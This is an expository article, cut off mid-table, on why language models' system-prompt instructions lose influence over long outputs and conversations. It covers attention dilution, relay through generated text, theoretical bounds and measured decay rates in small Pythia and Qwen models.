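# Why a language model's instructions lose influence as it writes, and how well guidance, reminders and training restore it

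## How a prompt steers a language model, and what fading means

A language model is a program that continues text. People steer it with written instructions, and a company that builds a product on a model normally puts its standing instructions in the system prompt, at the start of the text. Adherence is how often, or how fully, the output does what an instruction says. Instruction drift is a fall in adherence as a conversation or an answer grows longer. When this happens, the instruction is still in the context, which is all the text that the model processes before it produces the next word.

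Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, put twelve models through a scripted software-debugging session. At the second turn, each model opened a file of eight formatting rules, including a ban on bullet points and a requirement to put the incident number INC-08453 in every reply. Some turns later, Gamage requested a long incident report and checked it against the rules. Mistral Large 3 followed the bullet ban in 73% of its reports at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but included the incident number in all of them. The sessions peaked at about 35,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and leading models accept 128,000 or more, so the ban was in the context the whole time. Both rules came from the same file, so losing the file would not easily explain why the model kept following one rule but increasingly broke the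 other.

Anthropic's *Best practices* for its coding tool Claude Code similarly warns users that Claude may start "forgetting" earlier instructions as the context fills. The word is figurative, because these models don't erase the instructions.

### Tokens, layers and attention

A model splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. For any stretch of tokens it computes, for every entry in the vocabulary, the probability that this entry comes next. A sampling routine picks one token according to those probabilities and attaches it to the end, and the whole computation runs again on the longer text. The probability of a complete answer is therefore a product with one factor per token:

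p(answer | prompt) = p(token 1 | prompt) × p(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × p(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1 and 2) × …

The model's output becomes part of its input. When it produces the 500th token of an answer, 499 tokens of its own writing come between the prompt and the new token.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) briefly describes how they work. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every position and adds it to the vector already there. The running sum at a position is called its residual stream. After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with every entry in the vocabulary, giving each entry a raw score called a logit.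 The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all, so that the probabilities sum to one.

A layer updates the vector at each position in two ways. A small network processes each vector separately, and attention brings in information from other positions. Attention is the only step that moves information between positions, so it is the only way an instruction at the top of the context can affect a word 3,000 tokens later.

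What attention computes is a weighted average. For the current position i, the model scores every position j up to and including i, by multiplying a "query" vector from i with a "key" vector from j. Softmax turns these scores s (also called logits) into weights a, and the weights apply to a "value" vector v from each position:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik)

output_i = Σ_j a_ij · v_j

Each layer computes many of these averages in parallel, in units called heads. The weights within a head sum to one, so when one token's weight rises, the total weight on the others falls. This applies to the system prompt too, because it consists of ordinary tokens. Special markers show where it begins and ends, and training makes the model respond to those markers, but the architecture has no separate store for instructions.

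### The prompt gap

To find out how much an instruction contributes at a given moment, one can run the model twice on the same text, with the instruction and without it, and compare the two probabilities of the next token:

prompt gap = log p(next token | instruction, text so far) − log p(next token | text so far)

Li and colleagues' tests include the instruction "Always reply in French" and a question about what to do in London as a tourist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives the opening token "À" a probability of 0.4 with the instruction and 0.0005 without it. The ratio is 800, and the gap is its natural logarithm, about 6.7. If the instruction lowers the probability of an English opener such as "In" from 0.3 to 0.001, the gap is about −5.7. A gap of zero means the instruction doesn't change that token's probability.

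A single gap can be negative, but the average gap cannot be when each token is weighted by its probability with the instruction in place. That average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the gaps along a whole answer sum to log p(answer | instruction) − log p(answer). *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) averages this sum over prompts and responses to measure how strongly a model links prompts to responses.

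Information theory has a name for the single-token version too. *Temporal Guidance for Large Language Models* (2026) starts from pointwise mutual information, which compares the probability of two things occurring together with what it would be if they were unrelated. Write x for the next token, C for one part of the context and R for the rest of it:

log [ p(x, C | R) / ( p(x | R) · p(C | R) ) ] = log p(x | C, R) − log p(x | R)

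The right-hand side follows from the left by substituting p(x, C | R) = p(x | C, R) · p(C | R) and cancelling p(C | R). In that paper, C is the most recent stretch of text. If C is the instruction instead, the right-hand side is the prompt gap. Strictly, the identity requires the second run to average over everything that could have appeared in the instruction's place. Deleting the system prompt approximates this average in practice.

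The same comparison can also be used to generate text. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (Sanchez, Fan and colleagues, 2023) borrows a technique from image generation that exaggerates the difference between the two runs, so that the output follows the prompt more closely.

### The direct route and the route through the text

Once the answer about London is a full page of French, the model will still put nearly all its probability on French tokens if the instruction is deleted, because a page of French is usually followed by more French. The token "la" might get a probability of 0.50 with the instruction and 0.49 without it, a gap of 0.02 in natural log probability. The answer still follows the instruction perfectly, although the instruction now contributes almost nothing.

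An instruction can affect the next token directly, when the model attends to it, or indirectly, through the text the model has already written under its influence. The prompt gap measures only the direct effect, because both runs contain the same text.

Attention mixes information from the instruction into the vectors of the tokens that follow it, and later tokens can pick up that information from those vectors without going back to the instruction. Xiang (2026), in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, calls this relay. Relay is different from the route through the text, because deleting the instruction and keeping every word that followed removes relay but leaves the French page. Relay therefore counts towards the prompt gap.

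Xiang has some direct evidence that the generated text itself carries the prompt's language forward. Small models wrote freely from pairs of prompts, and a simple classifier tried to tell from a short window of the output which prompt had come before it. By 512 tokens the classifier could no longer detect a changed word, a paraphrase or a change of genre, but it could still detect a change of language, with 81% accuracy for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 84% for Pythia-160m, where guessing gives 50%. Yet when Xiang put the same human-written continuation after both prompts, the trace of the prompt's language inside Pythia-160m faded about as fast as that of a single changed word. Xiang's explanation is that the prompt tilts the first few tokens towards a language, and the text already written then keeps the output in that language. The classifier runs covered only three scenes, and the prompts were written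 in a language instead of asking for one, so the result is only suggestive for system prompts.

The text a model has already written doesn't reliably preserve an instruction either. In Xiang's runs with Qwen, between 4 and 11 of the 32 outputs per scene changed language partway through, mostly to Chinese, the model's dominant language. After such a change, the new text makes the wrong language more likely to continue, and only the instruction's direct influence or chance in sampling can bring the right one back.

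In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) measured something close to the prompt gap. They asked Llama-3.1-8B for poems on 1,089 topics and had it write the first 100 tokens of each. They then measured the probabilities of the same tokens after a prompt that presented the poem and asked for a rating. Token probabilities differed by 0.034 on average, against 0.010 when the second prompt only reworded the original request. The difference was largest at the start and shrank as the poem went on. The poem was identical in both runs, so the shrinkage cannot be a loss of adherence. It occurred because the predictions depended more on the lines already written. The extent of this effect varies by model. In gemma-2-9b-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, changing the task continued to have a clearly larger effect than rewording the request.

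A small prompt gap is therefore ambiguous unless someone also checks the output. The text written so far may be enough to keep the model following the instruction, or the instruction may have lost its influence while the output goes wrong. A large gap requires the same check, because an instruction can have a large effect and still not be followed. For example, an instruction to write in French could raise the chance of a French token from one in 10,000 to one in 20, a gap of more than 6, and the model would still choose English 19 times out of 20.

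The two routes may also explain why Mistral Large 3 kept including the incident number but stopped following the ban on bullets. Each reply that includes the number adds another INC-08453 to the context, where it serves as an example for the next reply. A reply without bullets is a less conspicuous example, so the ban presumably depends more on the model attending to the rule itself. This explanation is an inference from the pattern, and it must be incomplete, because Gemma 4 31B almost always followed the ban in the same sessions.

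### Along one output, across turns, from layer to layer

A prompt's influence can fade within a single output. A model writing a very long document may meet the prompt's requirements in the opening pages and miss them later, even with no new input in between.

Fading across the turns of a conversation differs from fading within a reply because the user's messages add text that the model did not write under the instruction. If the instruction is to reply in another language and the user writes English, every turn adds English to the context, so the accumulated text can pull the model away from the instruction as well as toward it. Li and colleagues let two chatbots with different system prompts talk to each other, and one of them drifted from its own instruction and gradually adopted the other's. They also tracked how much attention one head of LLaMA2-7B paid to the system prompt over 12 conversations.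 The share stayed nearly constant while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply from one reply to the next. A single head is weak evidence, but it suggests that a long answer and a long conversation may weaken an instruction in different ways.

Fading from layer to layer happens within the computation of a single token, so it doesn't depend on the length of the text. Suppose that by the middle layers attention has added information meaning "French" to the residual stream. Later layers add their own updates to the same vector, and these can outweigh or cancel the earlier one before the final layer turns the vector into logits. An instruction could therefore, in principle, be detectable in the middle layers but absent from the output, even on the first token of the first reply. More attention to the instruction would not obviously help then, because the information had already reached the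 residual stream.

### Failures that look like fading

A model may simply have too many instructions to follow them all. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) isolated this effect with rules that each replace one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini could handle about 37 or 38 such rules at 95% accuracy, and about half as many when replacements were as dense as possible. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), GPT-4o almost always followed most formatting instructions when each was given alone. It included a keyword 98% of the time, avoided forbidden keywords 95% of the time, and added a title every time. If it drops some of these instructions in a large batch, it probably isn't because it failed to understand them.

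When a conversation keeps adding constraints, load is easy to mistake for drift. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (2026) reports that accuracy fell from 72% at the first turn to 6% at the tenth for Qwen3-8B, and from 93% to 40% for the much larger gpt-oss-120b. But the number of active constraints was also growing. A model that keeps each constraint 95% of the time will keep all of ten only about 60% of the time, even if no single constraint has weakened. A fairer test holds the load constant. Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) did this in *SEQUOR* with one constraint over 50 turns, and adherence still fell. However, they used a sliding window when a conversation outgrew a model's context, so in some late turns the instruction may no longer have been in the context.

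Conflict between instructions can also be mistaken for fading. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) separates whether a model satisfies an instruction from which instruction prevails when two sources disagree. If the system prompt requires French and the user asks for English at turn 12, an English reply shows how the model ranks the two instructions, and the length of the conversation may be irrelevant. The timing of the decline can help distinguish conflict from fading. In the pressure condition of *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (2026), nearly nine tenths of the fall in Flash-Lite's adherence came between the first and second turns, with little change up to the fifth, and the neutral conversations showed no fall. That looks more like a reaction to the pressure than gradual fading.

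Models follow some instructions poorly from the start. *The Atomic Instruction Gap* (2025) describes models that struggle with simple, self-contained directives attached to multiple-choice questions, without a long conversation in which the directives could fade. GPT-4o did well with keywords and titles, but it met one type of character-count instruction only 62% of the time, even when that was the only instruction. A score of 60% on that instruction at turn 20 would therefore not indicate drift.

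Asking the model to repeat its instructions also doesn't show whether it will follow them. *StateWise* (2026) describes training that taught models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to track almost perfectly which constraints were in force. The models did not obey the constraints any better, and every Llama-3.1-8B variant with this supervised training went back to following withdrawn constraints about twice as often as before.

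A violation counts as drift only if the model earlier followed the same instruction under the same load. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) reports a failure in which GPT-5.4 was told at turn 9 never to recommend a product above $50, then recommended headphones for $349 at turn 17. This is drift only if the model had respected the limit in the turns between.

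## What theory predicts about a prompt's influence over long text

The attention weights in a head sum to one, so each token added to the context takes some weight away from the tokens already there. This is a reason to expect any system prompt's influence to fade. But a prompt's share of attention differs from its influence, and most of the theory concerns that difference.

### Dilution

Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over the whole context. If P prompt tokens are followed by t further tokens, each token gets a weight of 1/(P + t), and the prompt as a whole gets

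prompt share = P / (P + t)

For a prompt of 50 tokens, the share is 50% after 50 further tokens, 5% after 950 and 1% after 4,950. Once the text after the prompt is much longer than the prompt itself, doubling that text roughly halves the share. The share falls more slowly for a longer prompt. With a prompt of 2,000 tokens, it is still 29% after 4,950 further tokens.

Real attention heads do not attend evenly, but a fixed preference for the prompt only delays the decline in its share of attention. If each prompt token's logit is Δ higher than every other token's, softmax gives it e^Δ times the weight. A prompt of P tokens followed by t others then gets a share of P·e^Δ / (P·e^Δ + t), the same as an even head would give a prompt e^Δ times as long. With Δ = 2, a 50-token prompt counts as about 370 tokens and gets 28% of the attention after 950 further tokens and 7% after 4,950. Δ would have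 to grow with the logarithm of t to hold the share constant.

Xiang proves a version that holds for any pattern of attention. Let Δ now be the difference between the highest and lowest logits that a head computes at a position where it sees n tokens. The softmax denominator is at least n times the exponential of the lowest logit, so no token's weight can exceed e^Δ/n. The prompt's share is therefore at most P·e^Δ / (P + t). This bound forces the share towards zero as the text grows, provided that Δ has a limit that doesn't rise with the text's length. Most current models have such a limit, because they rescale each vector to a standard length before computing queries and keys, and fixed weight matrices can stretch that vector only by a limited factor.

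### Adding relay

Xiang's theorem bounds the prompt offset rather than the prompt's attention share, because attention share misses the influence that the prompt passes on indirectly through later tokens. The offset compares two runs of the model, which have different prompts followed by the same continuation. The offset D(l, i) is the size of the difference between the two runs' residual streams after layer l, at the i-th continuation token.

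The theorem covers transformers that use ordinary softmax attention over the whole context and normalise vectors before both attention and the small network in each layer. It also assumes that the vectors entering the normalisation never come close to zero, because rescaling a tiny vector to standard length would magnify a tiny difference between the runs. Xiang checked this assumption on sequences with up to 1,024 continuation tokens but did not prove it. The vectors stayed well away from zero in the Pythia models, but only by a small margin in the first layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B.

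The core of the proof is an inequality for a single layer:

D(l, i) ≤ K₁ · D(l−1, i) + K₂ · [average of D(l−1, j) over j = 1 … i] + K₃ · P/i

The K's depend on the model's weights but not on the length of the text. K₁ · D(l−1, i) is the difference already present at this token, which the residual stream carries upward and the layer may amplify. The average over earlier continuation tokens represents relay. K₃ · P/i is what the layer reads directly from the prompt, and dilution shrinks it as i grows.

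Applying the inequality layer by layer gives the theorem. The continuation tokens enter the model identical in both runs, so D(0, i) is zero and layer 1 has only the direct term, of order P/i. Layer 2 averages P/j over all positions up to i. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i grows like ln i, so the average is about P·(ln i)/i. Layer 3 averages that expression and gains another logarithm. After L layers and t tokens,

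D(L, t) ≤ C · P · (L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

which is of order P(log t)^(L−1)/t. Since t eventually outgrows any power of its logarithm, the offset goes to zero. The logarithms can slow this down a great deal, however. For 12 layers, the right-hand side falls only about as fast as t^(−0.42) near t = 1,000, and as t^(−0.57) near t = 1,000,000.

A sharper proof could not remove the logarithms in general. Xiang shows this with a simplified model that has an exact solution. Every head attends evenly, each layer multiplies the difference it collects by a fixed gain g, and the two prompts differ by the same amount at every position. The offset after layer 1 is g·P/(P + i), which is pure dilution. After layer 2 it is

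P/(P + i) · [2g + g² · (1/(P+1) + 1/(P+2) + … + 1/(P+i))]

The sum inside the brackets is close to ln((P + i)/P). With P = 50 and g = 1, the offset is 0.25 at token 950 and 0.066 at token 4,950, compared with 0.10 and 0.02 without relay. Relay therefore makes the offset larger and slows its decline, so that it shrinks by a factor of 3.8 between these two tokens instead of 5. Each further layer adds another logarithm, so with equal gains the exact solution has the same form as the bound.

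In this model, making the two prompts twice as different doubles the offset everywhere but doesn't change how fast it shrinks. The effect of changing a single word should fade at the same rate as the effect of changing the subject. Because the theory ignores content, it cannot by itself explain why one of Gamage's rules held while another from the same file faded.

### What follows for the next token

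Xiang's corollary extends the bound to the model's output. Given the same text so far, the next-token probabilities under the two prompts differ by at most some amount ε_t in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any set of tokens), and ε_t shrinks at the same rate as the bound on the offset. If the second prompt is the first with one instruction deleted, ε_t limits how much that instruction can still change the next-token probabilities. Because ε_t bounds differences in probability, not log-probability, a very unlikely token could still have a large prompt gap.

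This matters most for instructions that have not yet affected the text. When a model is told to write in French, the French it has already written helps keep it writing in French. But if a system prompt tells the model to give the number of the complaints desk when a customer mentions a refund, and no one mentions one for a very long time, the conversation contains no example of the behaviour for the model to continue. If the conversation were long enough, the model would be almost as likely to give the number without the instruction as with it.

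The corollary implies much less about long stretches of output, because it limits the prompt's effect on each token separately and small effects can add up. If ε_t were 1/t, the prompt could shift the probabilities at token 1,000 by at most 0.001. From token 1,000 to token 10,000, these limits add up to 2.3, and since no difference in probability can exceed 1, the bound rules out nothing over that stretch. One different token is also enough to make the two texts diverge, after which they no longer share the same preceding text. Xiang therefore says the result neither excludes a cumulative influence of the prompt nor shows that there is one.

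### Depth works against dilution

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, study the same problem by counting the paths information can take from an early token to the last position. In each layer, the information either stays where it is or moves to a later token. They bound the last position's sensitivity to an input token by a sum over all these paths, each weighted by the product of the attention weights along it (plus a contribution for staying in place). With five tokens and three layers, the first token has 15 paths to the end and the last token has one. A longer context weakens each path, and adding layers increases the number of paths. The paper uses "over-squashing" to mean the loss of information when many inputs have to pass into one final vector.

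The bound treats attention weights as independent of the input. It is also only an upper limit, so having many paths doesn't guarantee that a token's information survives. The paper's tests on Gemini 1.5 do suggest an advantage for early positions. When asked for the last element of a long row of ones ending in a zero, the model began to answer "one" once the row reached about 300 elements. It did considerably better when the zero came first.

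They also prove that if two sequences are identical except that one repeats its last token once more, their final vectors become arbitrarily close as the sequences grow, assuming that positional information fades with distance. Computers store these vectors with limited precision, so at some length the model can no longer distinguish the sequences. In Gemma 7B, the difference approached the limit of precision after only about 50 digits when the same digit was repeated, but took longer sequences to do so when the digits varied. Rounding could in principle erase a very small prompt offset in the same way.

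Xiang's theorem keeps the number of layers fixed and lets the text grow. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept the text length fixed and added layers, and they reached the opposite conclusion. As layers are added, the cumulative attention of every position converges on the first token, or on the whole prefix if the architecture treats the first K tokens as a shared prefix. This happens because information only moves forward through the text. Each layer reads vectors that already contain a mixture of earlier tokens, so the earliest tokens enter the mixture repeatedly.

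A formula in Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, makes it possible to see both limits at once. It assumes even attention and, in its simplest form, no residual connections. Let x be a token's relative position, from 0 at the start of the text to 1 at the end. After H layers, the token's influence on the final position is proportional to (ln 1/x)^(H−1) / (H−1)!, with the same power of the logarithm as in Xiang's model. Integrating this over a prompt that occupies the first fraction p of the text gives the prompt's share of the total influence:

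share = p · (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(H−1)/(H−1)!), where a = ln(1/p)

With one layer, the prompt's share of influence is p, its fraction of the tokens. If 50 prompt tokens are followed by 4,950 others, p is 1%. The prompt's share rises to 5.6% with two layers, 68% with six and 99.7% with twelve. As more layers are added, the sum approaches 1/p and the share approaches 100%, which is consistent with Wu and colleagues' result. If the depth is fixed at twelve, the share goes to zero as the text grows, as Xiang's theorem requires, but the text would have to reach about 5.8 million tokens before the share fell to half.

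Residual connections change this prediction because they let the newest token keep much of its own vector. Chowdhury finds that untrained Qwen2 and GPT-2 models are most sensitive to the start and the very end of a text and least sensitive to the middle. *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strongly each layer of a trained model mixes positions, then calculates how much each position should influence the output. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance between the calculated and measured influence profiles was 0.09, compared with 0.62 when the calculation left out residual connections.

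On this evidence, the top of the context is a favourable place for a system prompt. But these profiles describe only how much influence a position has, not whether the model uses the meaning of an instruction placed there. For example, trained models often give the first token a lot of attention that carries no information specific to the prompt, a pattern known as an attention sink.

### Attention that sharpens with length

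Dilution depends on the ceiling on logits, and a small change to attention removes that ceiling. Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, multiplies every logit by c·ln n, where n is the number of tokens in view and c is a number that each head learns. If one token's original logit exceeds all the others by m, its weight becomes

1 / (1 + (n − 1) · n^(−c·m))

This approaches 1 as n grows if m is greater than 1/c. Ordinary softmax has no such guarantee. In Nakanishi's example, c is 0.43 and one token leads all the others by 5. Ordinary softmax gives that token 13% of the weight among 1,000 tokens and 0.15% among 100,000, while the scaled version gives it more than 99.9% in both cases.

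Nakanishi also let a model with 162 million parameters learn a separate multiplier for every context length. The learned values closely followed a logarithm, so the model learned to compensate for dilution. In a second test, models trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens had to find a seven-digit number in a longer text. Those with scaled attention did this reasonably well up to about ten times the training length, whereas the standard model failed beyond short contexts. Dilution may not explain the whole difference, because Nakanishi changed a position-encoding setting 50-fold in every model before the test, without retraining, and this hurt the standard model even on short texts.

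Too much sharpening can also stop information from moving between tokens. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analysed a simplified layer in which every pair of different tokens has the same similarity ρ, and each token has similarity 1 with itself. If the multiplier is c·ln n with c below 1/(1 − ρ), attention becomes nearly even as the context grows. If c is above that value, each token attends only to itself. Chen and colleagues list YaRN, a method for extending context windows, and the 2023 Qwen models among systems that already use some form of length scaling.

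Other assumptions lead to other scaling laws. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) derives a power of n for tokens scattered at random around the query. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, trace several of the disagreements to the number of competing tokens whose logits lie close to the highest. Scaling widens the gaps between the scores a head already assigns, so it helps an instruction only where the instruction's tokens already score higher than nearly everything else. It would help less in a conversation full of tokens that score almost as high, and it would do harm where other tokens score higher.

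Xiang's theorem does not cover models with this kind of scaling, and Xiang expects them to retain prompt information for longer.

### A geometric account of conversations

Dilution depends on how much text follows the prompt, regardless of who wrote that text. Li and colleagues offer an account in which authorship matters. They start by observing that the vectors inside a neural network tend to point in roughly similar directions, forming a narrow cone.

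The theorem assumes that the system prompt's vectors lie close to a low-dimensional cone and that every head's weight matrices map vectors in this region to other vectors in it. Under these assumptions, everything the model generates stays in nearly the same cone. Attention weights are positive, so a head's output is a positively weighted sum of vectors from the cone, and such a sum cannot leave a convex cone. Adding this output to the residual stream also gives a vector in the cone. The same argument applies to every later token.

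The theorem allows vectors to lie slightly outside the cone, and this tolerance grows only once, however long the reply. For a cone with a half-angle of 60 degrees, a tolerance of up to 10% of a vector's length rises to about 20%. Li and colleagues prove this for a simplified model that leaves out the small networks and the normalisation, and uses its final vector directly as the next input.

User messages come from outside the model, so nothing keeps them in the cone. Li and colleagues prove that if user tokens pointed in completely random directions, the cone would almost certainly fill the whole space after slightly more than 4D tokens, where D is the length of the vectors. For LLaMA2-70B, D is 8,192, so this guarantee applies only after about 33,000 tokens, eight times as many as a LLaMA2 model can take in. Real messages are not random, so a second result is more relevant to them. If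 user text adds new dimensions to the cone, the original cone's share of the enlarged one shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions added. One of their examples is a switch to another language.

Li and colleagues conclude that attention to the system prompt should stay level while the model writes and drop when the user speaks. Their theorem does not quite establish this, because it describes where vectors can lie without calculating attention weights. They acknowledge not tracking how tokens are distributed inside the cone. If a head cannot distinguish between the tokens in a very narrow cone, it will attend to them evenly, and the prompt's share will fall as P/(P + t) throughout the reply. The theorem gives a reason why a model's own text might weaken the prompt's influence less than a user's text does, but not a reason to expect no weakening at all.

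### How far the theory reaches

Xiang's bound is informative only when t is much larger than P·e^Δ. In untrained Pythia-160m, the typical difference Δ between the highest and lowest logits was about 2, so this condition is easy to meet. After training, Δ was 17 to 18 in layers 1 to 3 and larger in the deep layers. Since e^17 is about 24 million, the bound for a 50-token prompt would become informative only after more than a billion tokens. The constant C can also grow exponentially with the number of layers. The decay exponents that Xiang measured in trained models, about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers, therefore neither confirm nor contradict the theorem.

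These numbers also mean that dilution need not be decisive at realistic lengths. A token whose logit is 17 higher than the rest can outweigh millions of others combined, so a trained head could in principle keep attending to an instruction throughout any conversation that fits in a context window. Whether heads do this depends on what they learned to attend to in training.

The two accounts also predict that the prompt's share of attention will fall at different times. With a system prompt of 50 tokens, user messages of 50 tokens and replies of 200, even attention would give the prompt a 50% share when the first reply begins, 17% when it ends and 14% after the next user message. Most of the loss would therefore happen while the model is writing. On the cone account, the share should stay level during the reply and drop at the user's message. The single attention head that Li and colleagues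 tracked showed the pattern the cone account predicts, but Xiang's prompt offset shrank without any change of speaker.

These observations can both be correct, since one concerns a head's attention and the other the trace left in the residual stream. Xiang's main measurements also used human-written continuations, which should act like a user's text under the cone account. In a preliminary run, Xiang made a more direct comparison by keeping the length fixed and changing only who wrote the continuation. The decay exponents for human-written and model-written text were within 0.1 of each other. This result favours dilution, although the run involved only a few prompts and no dialogue.

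## Measuring how fast the prompt's trace fades as text grows

The theorem's bound is too loose to predict anything about trained models at realistic text lengths, so Xiang also measured the prompt offset directly in small models from two families.

### Two prompts, one continuation

Xiang placed the same human-written Wikipedia passage after both prompts, so any difference in the hidden states between the two runs must come from the prompts. If the model had written freely after each prompt, the two texts would soon have differed, and the hidden states would then have differed because of the texts as well as the prompts.

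The main set has 400 pairs of prompts, 100 of each of four kinds: a sentence and a copy with one word replaced, a sentence and its paraphrase, an English sentence and its French translation, and two unrelated sentences. The prompts average about 30 tokens. Xiang tested each pair with eight different passages on Qwen2.5 and Pythia, whose developers released copies saved throughout training. The passages ran to 1,024 tokens for Pythia and 2,048 for Qwen. A smaller set of hand-written scenes, with pairs such as "It was raining in Paris today" and the same line with "snowing", extended the Pythia measurements to 1,920 tokens.

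At each layer, Xiang averaged the offset over windows of 16 tokens ending at token 16, 32, 64 and so on, and kept the part that all eight passages had in common. The decay exponent α describes how fast this part shrinks:

offset at token t ∝ t^(−α)

Suppose α is 0.6. Each doubling of the text's length then leaves 2^(−0.6), or 66%, of the offset. Token 1,024 is six doublings beyond token 16, so 64^(−0.6), or about 8%, of the offset at token 16 remains by then. With α = 1, the rate of pure dilution, 1.6% would remain. Under a power law, each halving takes more tokens than the one before. At α = 0.6, the text must become about 3.2 times as long to halve the offset, so the 8% left at token 1,024 would fall to 4% at about token 3,250.

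A small offset could still be easy to detect if hidden states varied even less from one passage to another. Xiang found that this variation stayed nearly constant along the text in the trained models, so α alone describes how quickly the prompt becomes undetectable.

### Training makes the trace fade faster

| Model | Layer 1, untrained | Layer 1, trained | Last measured layer, untrained | Last measured layer, trained |
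|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | not measured | 0.95 | not measured | 0.55 |

The values are the exponent α, averaged over the four kinds of pairs. A trained model retains less of its prompt than a network with random weights. In the last measured layer of Pythia-160m, the exponents imply that 22% of the offset at token 16 remains at token 1,024 in the untrained network, compared with 6% in the trained model.

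This makes sense because the Wikipedia passages have nothing to do with the prompts, and a model trained to predict text gains little from carrying an irrelevant sentence forward. Xiang ran a check that supports this reading, in which the sentences of the passages came in random order. Shuffling changed the exponents of untrained Pythia-160m by no more than 0.01, but it made the trace fade more slowly in the deep layers of trained models. For pairs that differ by one word, α in the last measured layer of Pythia-1b fell from 0.60 to 0.48. Xiang suggests that coherent text gives the deep layers relevant recent material to attend to, which displaces the prompt, but did not test this.

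The untrained results also show that the power law does not come from the statistics of language, since random weights contain none.

Xiang's simplified model predicts that the fading rate α is the same however much the prompts differ, and the measurements mostly match. In trained Pythia-160m, α was 0.70 when the prompts were two unrelated sentences and 0.69 when they differed by one word. It was lower for paraphrases, at 0.59, so after training the rate depends somewhat on what differs between the prompts.

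Some of the decay in trained models also comes from the offset changing direction. As the text grows, the offset's direction depends more on the particular passage, so the part common to all passages shrinks faster than the offset as a whole. In layers 6 to 11 of Pythia-160m, Xiang measured an α of 0.52 to 0.57 for the full size of the offset and 0.58 to 0.67 for the common part. The prompt still alters the hidden state, but a detector would need access to the text to recognise the alteration.

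Extrapolating the exponents to longer texts is risky. In trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, the decay slowed between tokens 1,024 and 2,048, with a local exponent of only 0.24 in layer 1. Xiang ruled out sampling bias, a difference in the two prompts' first tokens, and the structure of the passages as causes of the slowdown. Attention to the prompt in layer 1 followed 1/t on average, but it swung about 30% above and below that trend from one doubling of the text's length to the next, probably because of how the model encodes position.

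### Direct reading and relay

Xiang split every attention update into contributions from prompt tokens and from continuation tokens, to separate the prompt's direct influence from influence relayed through the continuation.

In untrained Pythia-160m, relay explains why the prompt's trace lasts so long. From layer 2 upward, relay accounted for 73 to 97% of the squared offset in the last window. In layer 11, the relayed part hardly faded, with an exponent of 0.01. The direct part faded with an exponent of about 0.7 in every layer, which is what evenly spread attention gives for prompts of this length over this range.

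Early training weakens both the direct path and the relay path. After 512 training steps, the exponents beyond the first layer were 0.82 to 0.96 for the direct path and 0.38 to 0.52 for the relay path.

By the end of training, the split is harder to interpret. In layers 6 to 11, the direct part faded with an exponent of about 0.4 and the relay part with about 0.2, but their sum faded with about 0.6. The sum can fade faster than either part because the two increasingly point in opposite directions and partly cancel. As an invented example, if the direct part shrinks from 10 to 4 and relay shrinks from 5 to 3 but turns to point the other way, the sum falls from 15 to 1. Xiang regards only the sum as reliable at this stage, so the measurements don't establish whether a fully trained model loses its prompt mainly because direct reading weakens or because relay does.

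### When the fading appears in training

Xiang tested the same 400 pairs on eight saved copies of Pythia-160m from different points in training. In the last measured layer, α was 0.36 at the start, 0.41 at step 128, 0.52 at step 256 and 0.68 at step 512. It then stayed between 0.62 and 0.66 until training ended at step 143,000. The rise took place between roughly 0.3 and 1 billion training tokens, very early in the run.

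Attention also became less even over the same interval. On a scale where 1 means perfectly even attention, layer 12's score fell from 0.95 at step 128 to 0.54 at step 512. Attention sinks appeared later, so they cannot have started the faster fading. In every layer that Xiang checked, the first token received at most 0.3% of the attention up to step 1,000. Layer 1's exponent also changed late, staying near 0.73 until step 1,000 and reaching 0.96 by step 4,000.

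Dilution is present before training, but the loss of relay results from training. If this is right, different training might preserve more of the prompt's trace, but Xiang gives a training timeline for only one small model.

### Cancelling dilution

To test whether dilution causes the decay, Xiang added a bias to the logits that later tokens assign to the prompt:

bias = ln(n / P)

Here n is the number of tokens in view and P is the length of the prompt. Softmax turns the bias into a factor of n/P on each prompt token's weight before normalisation. With a prompt of 50 tokens and 950 tokens after it, the factor is 20. If attention were otherwise even, the prompt would get 5% of the weight without the bias and about 51% with it. The share stays close to half as the text grows further.

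A bias this strong might flatten the decay simply by disrupting the model. As a placebo, Xiang applied the same bias to an equally long span at the start of the continuation. The results for the last measured layer of trained Pythia-160m were:

| Condition | α | Offset left from token 16 to token 1,024 | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 0.65 | 7% | none |
| Bias on the prompt | 0.25 | 35% | 16.1% |
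| Placebo bias | 0.53 | 11% | 10.3% |

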